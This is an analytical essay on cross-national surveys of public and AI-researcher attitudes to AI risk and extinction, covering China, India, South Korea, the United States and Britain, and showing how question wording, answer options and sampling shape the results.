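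Trust in the government is another possible reason for calm. In the CNN report, a 22-year-old business student in Beijing says the government is "absolutely capable" of managing the risks of AI. An Edelman survey cited there found that 86% of Chinese respondents trusted their own government to do what is right, compared with 39% of Americans. Someone who believes the state will step in can regard AI as dangerous in principle and still expect no catastrophe. The Chinese figure may be high partly because some respondents did not feel able to express distrust.

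The closest recent Chinese data on loss of control is about weapons. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, just over 950 Chinese respondents rated the statement that machines must never decide over life and death without human control. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly agree), the average was 5.49, only slightly above the 5.36 average for the claim that AI would greatly expand China's economy. On average, then, Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI's economic effects and also wanted humans to keep control of life-and-death decisions.

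Their support for human control was weaker when the question was more concrete. When asked how appropriate it would be for an AI defence system to detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention, they gave an average rating of 4.98, well above the middle of the scale. This was the lowest rating among the military uses listed, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that machines must never kill on their own. Some respondents may have pictured unmanned enemy equipment, and others may have tended to agree with whatever they were asked. Wanting a human in charge of a weapon is also different from fearing that AI will escape all human control.

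Corvino and Li's students answered before Beijing and Washington began to argue about extinction by AI. In September 2026, after the warnings from Anthropic staff, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* described a split in the official response. Chinese regulators were planning for AI that escapes human oversight, and the state newspaper Global Times wrote of "risks of loss of control". But Global Times also called Anthropic's proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering. Brian Tse, head of the AI safety group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. If Chinese readers follow the official line, they may now accept a question about losing control of AI more easily than one about extinction, which they are likely to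 associate with American companies trying to hold China back.

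## India and South Korea

How worried Indians and South Koreans appear also depends on the question. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries that Pew Research Center conducted in the first half of 2025. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Only 16% of South Koreans and 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited, the two lowest shares, compared with 50% of Americans. But in GlobeScan's ranking of Generation Z, India tied for first with the United States, while South Korea came 21st of 33 markets.

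Ipsos ran a third survey, for Google, in September and October 2025, interviewing about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries. Respondents chose from four answers, none of them neutral: excited about AI's possibilities, mostly excited but somewhat concerned, mostly concerned but somewhat excited, and concerned about its risks. In the table, the first four rows come from Pew, the fifth from GlobeScan and the last three from Ipsos.

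| Answer | India | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 39% | 61% | 38% |
| Mainly excited | 16% | 22% | 10% |
| No answer (remainder) | 26% | 1% | 2% |
| Dangers of AI "very serious", Generation Z | 40% | 21% | 40% |
| Concerned or mostly concerned, no neutral option | 31% | 34% | 66% |
| Excited or mostly excited, no neutral option | 69% | 65% | 33% |
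| Used an AI tool in the past year | 86% | 72% | 54% |

These questions are all about general concern, so none measures fear of extinction. But they show how far a country's position can move when the question and the respondents change.

### Who answers in India

When Pew interviewed Indians face to face, 35% said they had heard or read nothing about AI, 32% a little and 14% a lot, and the rest did not answer. In the online survey for Google, only 6% of Indians said they knew nothing about AI tools, and 39% said they knew a lot. The two questions differ, but most of the gap probably comes from who took part, since an interviewer can visit people who are rarely or never online. A telephone poll would probably give results between the two, since it would reach people who have a phone but no internet connection.

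India's low concern in Pew's survey is partly due to people not choosing an answer. About 26% of Indians gave none of the three answers, the largest such share in any of the 25 countries. Excluding them raises the share of Indians who are mainly concerned from 19% to 26%. The same adjustment puts Americans at 51%, so the gap between the two countries narrows only from 31 points to about 25.

About 74% of the Indians surveyed gave a view on the increased use of AI, but only 46% said they had heard even a little about it. At least 28% therefore gave a view without saying they had heard anything about AI. They may have been guessing from the question or giving their view of new technology in general.

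The same problem affects a result that might otherwise explain Indians' low concern about AI. Poushter and colleagues report that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in the survey, and 71% had a lot of trust. Since 35% had heard nothing about AI, at least 24% trusted India to regulate something they had heard nothing about. This trust probably reflects confidence in the Indian state rather than a judgement of its AI policy. Such confidence could still reduce concern about AI, as trust in the government may in China, but it would reduce concern about almost anything.

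GlobeScan's young Indians are a different group because they are young and answered online. Youth alone does not explain their 40% well, since Pew found no significant difference in concern between younger and older Indians, and only 19% of those under 35 had heard a lot about AI. Being online may be a better explanation, but in the Google survey, Indians online leaned towards excitement by 69% to 31%, and only 9% chose plain concern about the risks.

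Indians online may hold strong views in both directions. In the survey for Google, 31% chose the most excited of the four answers, a share exceeded only in Nigeria, and 45% trusted AI "a great deal" to give accurate information. Or they may choose the strongest option more readily, whatever the topic. GlobeScan's data on other global problems could help distinguish between these explanations. If young Indians called nearly every problem on the list very serious, the 40% would mean much less than if they had singled out AI.

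Indians have also become more nervous about AI. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), nervousness about AI products and services rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by 2 points. The figures come from the Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly survey of about thirty countries. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise of nearly 14 points in any of thirty countries. The rise could reflect a real change in opinion or a change in the kind of people interviewed.

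The rise is harder to dismiss because attitudes elsewhere have changed so little. Ipsos (2026), summarising the following year's AI Monitor, reports that opinion has not shifted much since a sudden change between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. India is an exception. Stanford HAI reports that more than 80% of Indian employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly in 2025, compared with 58% worldwide. If experience with AI eases fear, as Neil Chilson expects, Indian nervousness should have been falling. Using AI at work may make people more aware that it could replace them, though the nervousness question doesn't cover reasons.

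India's high figure on Ipsos' earlier question about a rogue AI program fits GlobeScan's result better than Pew's. But Ipsos and GlobeScan both mostly missed Indians who are not online, so their surveys give little idea of how many people in the whole country fear a catastrophe.

### What South Koreans fear

South Koreans are calm about AI although relatively few have heard much about it. In Pew's telephone survey, 21% had heard or read a lot about AI, well below the median of 34% across the 25 countries, and another 21% had heard nothing. Among adults under 35, 52% had heard a lot, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Of the South Koreans who had heard a lot, 39% were mainly excited about AI, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

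South Koreans appear much less calm in domestic polls. Hankook Research's *2025년 인공지능 인식조사* (2025), a Korean-language report on attitudes to AI, describes an online survey of 1,000 adults in June 2025. The polling company asked how strongly people felt each of six emotions about recent progress in AI. Curiosity was the most common, at 82%, followed by expectation (79%), suspicion (63%), fear (60%), friendliness (47%) and hostility (37%).

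Hankook Research found that 60% of South Koreans felt some fear, but only 16% told Pew they were mainly concerned. Both can be true because Hankook Research asked about each emotion separately, while Pew asked which was stronger. Since 79% of Hankook Research's respondents felt expectation and 60% felt fear, at least 39% must have felt both. Most of the fear was mild, with 12% feeling it very strongly and 48% to some degree.

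The sample may not represent South Korea well. Hankook Research drew it from a pool of about 970,000 people, filling quotas for region, sex and age. It invited 35,245 people, and 1,000 (2.8%) completed the questionnaire. People interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, and 75% of respondents said they were interested in it.

South Koreans aged 18 to 29 were the least afraid, at 46%, compared with 66% of people in their fifties and 66% of those aged 70 or older. An earlier Hankook Research survey found that 68% of the youngest group had used a conversational AI service, compared with one or two in ten people over 50. The company suggests that young people fear AI less because they use it rather than imagine it in the abstract.

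The company's own tables give some reason to doubt its explanation. People who noticed advances in AI in their daily lives were more likely to feel fear than those who did not, at 62% against 53%, and people interested in AI were more afraid than the uninterested by the same margin. This does not refute the explanation, because people can notice AI without using it. But fear in the whole population stayed level while AI became more familiar. It was 58% in April 2023, 61% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, while the share who felt friendly towards AI rose from 37% to 47%. If using AI reduced fear by much, the national figure would probably have started to fall, so young people may be less afraid for other reasons.

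### A Korean question about aggressive AI

In November 2023 Hankook Research asked another 1,000 adults online whether they agreed with statements about AI's effects on society, including that a physical threat would be possible if AI became aggressive. Some 79% agreed with that statement, 31% of them strongly, and 15% disagreed.

The wording makes the statement easy to accept, so high agreement does not necessarily show widespread fear of losing control of AI. Respondents had to judge only whether AI could pose a physical threat if it became aggressive. Someone who thinks AI will never become aggressive can still agree. The statement also does not mention humanity, so someone imagining a single dangerous robot can agree too.

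At least 63% of South Koreans agreed with each of the eleven statements, some hopeful and some gloomy. The one about a physical threat ranked ninth, behind those on greater efficiency at work (91%), hacking and loss of privacy (87%) and the replacement of human labour (85%), among others. A tendency to agree with any survey statement may therefore have raised the 79%, although people could sensibly agree with all eleven.

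A later question in the same survey is better evidence, because respondents had to choose which problem society should prepare for first. The replacement of human labour was picked by 32%, hacking by 20% and the possibility of a physical threat from AI by 17%. About one in six South Koreans therefore put physical harm ahead of lost jobs and inequality. Some of them may have been thinking of accidents with machines, so the 17% isn't an estimate of how many expect a catastrophe.

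Older South Koreans were more likely than younger ones to agree that AI could be dangerous. Among people aged 60 and over, 85% agreed that an aggressive AI could be a physical threat, compared with 61% of those aged 18 to 29. Only 7% of the youngest group put the physical threat first, compared with 22% of people in their fifties. The oldest group had used AI services the least, at 40% compared with 85% of the youngest, but 81% of them viewed a future with AI positively, slightly more than the 77% of the youngest.

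Other South Korean surveys cover more ordinary risks. The science ministry questioned 765 people online in the summer of 2024. *Six out of 10 Koreans believe AI brings more benefits than risks*, a news report on the results, lists malfunctions and other technical errors (18.5%) and malicious use (18.3%) among the risks people named. As early as June 2017, the Korea Institute of Public Administration had Gallup Korea survey experts about the risks that the spread of AI might bring.

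### What the middle option hides

In Pew's survey, 61% of South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, the largest share in any of the 25 countries. This answer could come from people who are both very hopeful and very frightened, or from people with no strong feelings. Ipsos's survey for Google, which had no neutral option, found 65% of South Koreans leaning towards excitement and 34% towards concern. These shares are 43 and 18 points higher than Pew's, so if opinion was the same in both surveys, about seven in ten people in Pew's middle group leaned towards excitement. This estimate is rough because Pew telephoned people and asked about AI in daily life, while Ipsos interviewed them online and asked about its possibilities and risks.

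South Koreans look calmer than Americans whether or not a survey offers a neutral answer. The gap in concern between the two countries was 34 points in Pew's survey, which offered one, and 32 in Ipsos's survey for Google, which did not. The neutral answer matters more in other comparisons. Italians were 34 points more concerned than South Koreans in Pew's survey but only 16 points more concerned in the Ipsos survey, where 50% of Italians leaned toward concern. The gap between India and South Korea was small in both surveys, but it reversed when the neutral answer was removed.

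A more serious problem for studying catastrophe is that all these questions ask people to weigh positive views of AI against negative ones, so a person who fears a catastrophe can still answer that she is mainly excited. The answers can therefore differ from judgements of how dangerous AI is. In Pew's survey, 34% of Italians under 35 were mainly concerned, about twice the share among South Koreans of all ages. But GlobeScan found that 13% of Italy's Generation Z called the dangers of AI very serious, compared with 21% of South Korea's.

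Ipsos reports in its 2026 summary that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common worldwide, and that the same people increasingly feel both. If so, questions that ask respondents to weigh one against the other will become less useful for finding people who fear an AI catastrophe. These questions already work poorly in South Korea, where most people choose the middle option. In India, 39% chose the middle option and 26% gave no answer, so nearly two-thirds of the people Pew interviewed did not lean either way.

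## AI researchers by region

Pollsters have rarely asked the public in both Asia and the West the same question about extinction. AI researchers are easier to compare because AI Impacts has sent the same questions to researchers from both regions. On the extinction question in its October 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe. On another question in that survey, about how good or bad the results of advanced AI would be, researchers from the two regions gave the worst outcome the same median probability. Neither result suggests that growing up in Asia makes people less afraid of AI.

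### What AI Impacts asked

The survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was run by AI Impacts. AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and offered them $50 or an equivalent charity donation. Invitations reached 18,459 people, and 2,778 (15%) answered.

Each respondent got one of three extinction questions at random. All three asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this, another asked the same but added "within the next 100 years", and the third asked for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause it. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report how many people answered each version.

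| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Respondents who were asked about a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about an AI catastrophe in general, even though the first event is a narrower case of the second and can't be more likely. Mentioning a loss of control probably made a catastrophe easier to imagine. The added words doubled the median from 5% to 10%, and the gap between the regions is the same size.

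Everyone also answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The table shows the median for each effect by where respondents took their first degree. The medians don't add up to 100% because each is the middle answer for one effect.

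| Outcome | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment (extinction question) | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe) |
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Researchers with a first degree from Asia look more worried on the extinction question than those with a first degree from North America. They look more hopeful on the HLMI question, although both groups gave the worst outcome the same median probability. Neither result supports the idea that researchers from Asia are unusually calm about the worst case.

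The two questions may give different results because only one tells people to assume that HLMI will exist. The two Chinese surveys differ in wording in a similar way. If more North American graduates doubt that anyone will ever build HLMI, their median estimate of extinction risk would be lower even if both groups thought HLMI equally dangerous.

### How large the regional gap is

The gap between medians of 10% and 5% may reflect only a small difference in opinion. People asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more people choose the higher figure. Among all respondents who saw the general version of the question, 47% gave at least 10%. Suppose about 39% of them were Asian graduates, as among those who forecast the arrival of HLMI. If 50% of the Asian graduates and 45% of everyone else gave at least 10%, the overall share would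 be 47%, and the two medians could still be 10% and 5%.

The real difference may be larger than the five-point gap between the medians, or the gap may be partly due to chance. Grace and colleagues report the regional medians on extinction without a significance test or the number of answers from each region. They do report the number of answers for the HLMI forecasts: 624 from Asian graduates, 499 from European, 414 from North American and 72 from others. If the proportions were the same for the extinction question, about 510 Asian and 340 North American graduates saw its general version. The margin of error for a difference between groups of that size is about 7 points, so chance alone could produce a gap of five. Combining all three versions would reduce the margin to about 5 points. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so other researchers could calculate the share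 in each region who gave at least 10%, which would be more informative than the medians.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023. A rise of about four points was therefore enough to double the median for the whole sample, to match the figure for Asian graduates a year earlier.

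This rise could reflect a real change of opinion during a year of fast progress in AI, or a change in who answered. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. If a larger share of them were Asian graduates than in the earlier survey, the median would probably have risen without anyone changing their mind. Portfolio gives no results by region, so it doesn't show whether the gap between Asia and North America has lasted.

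*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls AI Impacts' 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws names. AI Impacts collected the answers long before the warnings from Anthropic staff in September 2026.

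### Earlier dates for human-level AI

The regions differ more clearly in when they expect human-level AI (HLMI). In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Asian graduates expected HLMI significantly sooner than North American graduates did. In 2023 they expected it 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. The year by which the whole sample gave HLMI a 50% chance also moved, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Portfolio gives 2042 for the 2024 survey.

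These dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI by given years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. This difference is larger than the gap between the regions. It doesn't explain that gap, because respondents received the two formats at random, but it suggests that few of them had a firm date in mind.

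Expecting HLMI sooner could raise a researcher's estimate of extinction risk without any difference in temperament, because it leaves less time to learn how to control HLMI. But the Asian graduates also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome. Together, these answers seem to reflect confidence that AI will become very powerful more than fear. Zeng and Sun found the same combination among Chinese scholars, most of whom saw a risk to human existence in strong AI.

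Regional differences in how researchers see AI progress may have less to do with culture than with other differences between researchers, such as their field. Seniority is a poor explanation, because Grace and colleagues found that time in the field and number of citations had no significant effect on forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Employers probably don't explain the regional gap in estimates of extinction risk either, because academics and industry researchers had the same median, 5%.

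### What a first degree in Asia measures

These results group researchers by where they took their first degree, so a graduate of a Chinese university who now works in California counts as Asian. The 10% figure therefore doesn't measure opinion in Asian laboratories, and it can't show whether researchers at a company in Beijing worry more about extinction than those at one in San Francisco.

The country of a researcher's first degree, though, is probably a better test of the cultural explanation than country of residence, because most students take a first degree where they grew up. If growing up in Asia produced lasting calm about AI, some of that calm should remain among researchers who took their first degree in Asia and then moved abroad. The 2023 results show no sign of it.

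Asia is a broad category, however. Among the young people GlobeScan surveyed, Indians were among the most likely to call the dangers of AI very serious and the Japanese among the least likely. A single median for researchers from both countries could hide an equally wide split, or mostly reflect whichever country has the most researchers at these venues.

Researchers who publish at these venues differ from the public in their own countries in that they read and write papers in English. They also answered the extinction questions in English, which avoided differences between translations, although some respondents may have understood "disempowerment" less precisely than others. Because they work in English, Asian graduates in the survey had probably seen English-language warnings about AI far more often than their compatriots. If such warnings cause fear, researchers from different regions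 should give similar answers even where their publics do not. The researchers' similar answers are therefore compatible with the exposure explanation and count more against a purely cultural one.

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, which implies a response rate of about 13%. The reward may have contributed to the lower rate, because invitees in some countries could only direct it to charity. The shortfall was much larger for researchers in industry, who were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. These differences don't show that non-respondents hold different views, but non-respondents greatly outnumber respondents in every region.

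### Objections to the extinction question

The most basic objection is that the question suggests the idea it is supposed to measure. A researcher who has never thought about extinction by AI might write 5% because 0% seems overconfident, and her answer then counts as a belief that the risk is real. This would make the similarity between regions less informative, since people everywhere might choose the same small round numbers.

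The survey provides some evidence for this objection. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. In Grace and colleagues' ordering, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh, behind misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, among others. Respondents could therefore give extinction a probability of 5% or more and still think other problems deserved more concern. As with the Beijing students, a low rank doesn't show that the stated fears were insincere.

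The question about HLMI was harder to avoid, because respondents could not continue the survey without answering it. Only 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcomes, and the rest gave zero to at least one. This suggests that many respondents did not automatically spread the 100% over the five outcomes and leave a little for "extremely bad", as someone with no opinion might.

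Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers after seeing example odds for other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues discuss this finding and reply that AI researchers may be less sensitive to such examples because they have more expertise and more training with numbers. That is plausible, but AI Impacts has not tested it by giving half of its respondents the same kind of examples.

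The same study reported much lower figures from experts. In 2022, its AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Its superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. Part of the difference from AI Impacts' 5% is due to the question, since Karger and colleagues asked only about extinction. AI Impacts also included permanent disempowerment, so a respondent could answer 10% while thinking humans were far more likely to survive without power than to die out. Portfolio warns readers for the same reason not to treat the 2024 figures as the probability of extinction.

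Other surveys of researchers give different impressions depending on the question. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which used the same five outcomes for HLMI, 524 researchers gave a median probability of 2% to "extremely bad". In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war this century. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the second survey's target population took part, and the question was about plausibility rather than probability.

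The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that expert surveys suffer from selection bias as well as framing effects, since they may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers might expect HLMI sooner and give higher probabilities to both very good and very bad outcomes. Critics could also suspect the opposite bias, that people already worried about extinction are the most eager to take part.

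Grace and colleagues tried to limit both kinds of selection. They told invitees only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, although the emails included links to earlier surveys. After a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate, they offered it to attract people with no special interest in the subject. They argue that few respondents can have been campaigners on the issue, because only 10.3% had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is only partly reassuring. According to one of the paper's tables, 1,113 people, about 40% of all respondents, had thought about these effects either "a lot" or "a great deal".

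That table has a more serious problem, which is that it conflicts with another table in the same appendix. It shows that 71% of the people who had thought a lot about these effects gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The other table gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, so at least one table is wrong. The extinction question is safer evidence. People who had thought more gave a median of 9% on it, and those who had thought less gave 5%. Grace and colleagues use the link between thought and higher estimates to argue that further reflection would not make respondents' estimates fall sharply. They also accept that worry may lead people to think about the subject more.

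Their broader defence is that the answers agree across several question wordings, surveys, types of employer and regions. They consider this robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. The agreement makes it unlikely that one badly written question produced the result. It is a weaker reply to the objection that the surveys plant the idea, because all the compared questions mention human extinction. An open question about the long-run dangers of AI, asked before any mention of extinction, would test that objection directly. Comparing the answers by region would show whether researchers from Asia raise the danger unprompted as often as Americans do.

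Most respondents saw some risk from AI themselves, but in 2023, 55% thought that people's concerns about its future risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. A researcher can hold both views if she thinks the public is worried about the wrong things, or for the wrong reasons.

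## Question wording and translation

The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts all answered in English, while members of the public usually answer polls in their own languages. Even within one language, the wording of a question can matter more than nationality. In Public First's September 2026 poll, the highest and lowest of the six countries were about ten points apart. In polls of Americans from 2023 to 2026, the share who appeared to take extinction by AI seriously ranged from 4% to 73%, depending on the question.

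### One country, many answers

In April 2023 YouGov tested whether its questionnaire had produced its finding that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. In the first poll, of 20,810 adults, that question came after one about a pause in AI development, which quoted an open letter's fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback from the press and on social media, YouGov polled another 1,000 adult citizens with a new questionnaire. It first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause, then listed AI among nine possible causes, let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and asked about the pause later. Again, 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

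The "impossible" option made little difference, probably because the 10% who chose it would otherwise have said they weren't concerned. But YouGov made all the changes at once, so the result doesn't show that each change had little effect. Dropping the letter's warning may have lowered concern while the list of other disasters raised it.

YouGov isolated the effect of wording on support for a pause by giving three versions of the question to random groups. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the letter's warning, and 60% with the warning and a reply from its critics. The version with only the warning was identical to the question in the first poll a few days earlier, where 69% had supported a pause. That eight-point difference between questionnaires was twice the largest gap between the three versions. The letter was fresh news during the first poll, which may explain much of the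 difference. Later that month, Rethink Priorities found 51% support with a question that described the signatories as "some" technology leaders and mentioned others who disagreed. It counted 20% of respondents as neutral.

People report more worry about extinction when a question names a cause than when it asks about extinction in general. In YouGov's second poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, compared with 46% for AI and 66% for nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity is worried that humanity will end. Answers about likelihood show the same pattern. About 51% thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, but 70% thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe it out. Some of the 70% may have had a later date in mind, though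 few people who fear nuclear war can expect it to be more than a thousand years away. AI researchers made a similar mistake when a survey by AI Impacts mentioned a loss of control.

Time limits seem to lower the figures. YouGov's 44% was for a question with no date, while Rethink Priorities found 22% for extinction within fifty years and 9% for extinction within ten. Only the two Rethink Priorities figures come from the same survey, and they are hard to compare because the same people answered both questions. Respondents who notice that the fifty-year period includes the first ten will rate the fifty-year risk at least as high, which may exaggerate the effect of the date.

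For a 2019 report on American attitudes, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 2,000 people whether AI would create or destroy jobs, and randomly gave them a horizon of 10, 20 or 50 years or none at all. The horizon made no significant difference to their answers (Appendix C). Answers about extinction may differ, because the chance of extinction can only grow as the period gets longer, while a loss of jobs can be temporary. Nobody seems to have randomly varied the horizon in a question about extinction by AI, so the effect of the horizon alone remains uncertain.

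Rethink Priorities also checked whether respondents might be understating their fear of extinction so as not to seem unhinged, or exaggerating it so as not to seem naive. It asked them to guess what share of Americans thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, somewhat above the 9% who said so themselves. The gap could mean that a few people understated their fear, but Rethink Priorities points out that respondents may simply have overestimated how worried others were.

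### American polls since 2025

More recent polls differ just as much. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the non-profit behind the open letter, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". In a 2023 YouGov poll, 17% said extinction by AI was very likely. The Institute's question was easier to agree with, because significant harm is far less severe than extinction and respondents could say yes while expecting companies to install the safeguards. Opinion may also have changed between the two polls.

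In a poll that Android Central describes, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% that it would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change. At least 13% must have thought both likely. Respondents may have judged the two possible futures separately instead of predicting one. Only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A real fall from 53% to 27% would be hard to explain in a period when warnings became more prominent, so the difference probably comes mostly from the questions and samples.

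Jain also found that 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, while 25% thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that highly. Only about 2% both ranked AI highly and thought extinction likely. The other two-thirds or so of those who ranked AI highly were presumably worried about something else, such as jobs. Jain attributes the gap to dangers remaining theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives. That seems plausible, though voters may also have found "likely" an easy answer to tick.

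Two September 2026 polls came out within two weeks of each other. Public First found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, while Quinnipiac found 73% concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's question was easier to accept because "could", "potentially" and "threaten" all weaken it. News in the second half of September may also have added a few points. The strongest answers differed more than the totals, with 38% "very concerned" in the Quinnipiac poll and 17% answering "almost certainly" in the Public First poll.

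| Poll | What Americans judged | How they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll, April 2023 | AI causing the end of the human race | Level of concern | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, second poll, April 2023 | The same, among nine causes | Level of concern, with an earlier "impossible" option | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, second poll, April 2023 | The same, with no date | Likelihood | 44% very or somewhat likely |
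| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction by AI within 50 years | Likelihood | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction by AI within 10 years | Likelihood | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The most likely cause of extinction | One choice from a list | 4% chose AI |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards | Likelihood | About 50% very likely |
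| Android Central, 2025 | AI destroying humanity | Likelihood | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Jain, May–June 2026, registered voters | Extinction because of AI | Likelihood | 27% likely |
| Blaze Media, on Public First, September 2026 | AI destroying humanity | Size of the risk | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | Level of concern | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

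Survey questions about worry may reveal little about what exactly people are worried about. Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll found 80% of 1,397 adults very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. Six months later, the figure for a question about human survival was only seven points lower, though the two polls surveyed different people.

Measured concern about AI acting on its own also depends on whether the question offers human misuse as an alternative. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, an account of a poll published on 18 September 2026, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents and 52% about humans using AI to harm humanity.

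The answer options also affect results on policy questions. Public First offered a pause or continued development, and 48% of Americans chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. Someone who wanted slower development had no obvious answer in Public First's poll. Britain and Germany differed by only six points on Public First's question, which is less than the difference an extra option can make.

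Journalists then reworded the results. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's statement that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. Taken literally, that figure is too low, because people who call the risk very low also think AI could do it. In Russian, Kommersant's *Politico* described the 63% as seeing a "real risk", which sounds stronger than "moderate". Readers in two countries may therefore form different ideas of American opinion from the same poll.

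In YouGov's second poll, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if, as Neil Chilson believes, people fear AI because they haven't used it. Age explains some of the difference, since young people tend to use AI more, and 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Early users in 2023 may also have been unusual. But translation can't be the cause, because the comparison is within one country.

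### Asking without a list

Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked British adults on Prolific, an online panel, to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. After quality checks, 1,452 people remained. A language model sorted their answers into categories such as "Technology: AI", which covered any reference to robots or AI, and staff then checked each one by hand. Rethink Priorities compares the results with a 2023 YouGov poll, in which British respondents picked up to three causes from a list.

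| Cause | Written down unprompted, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

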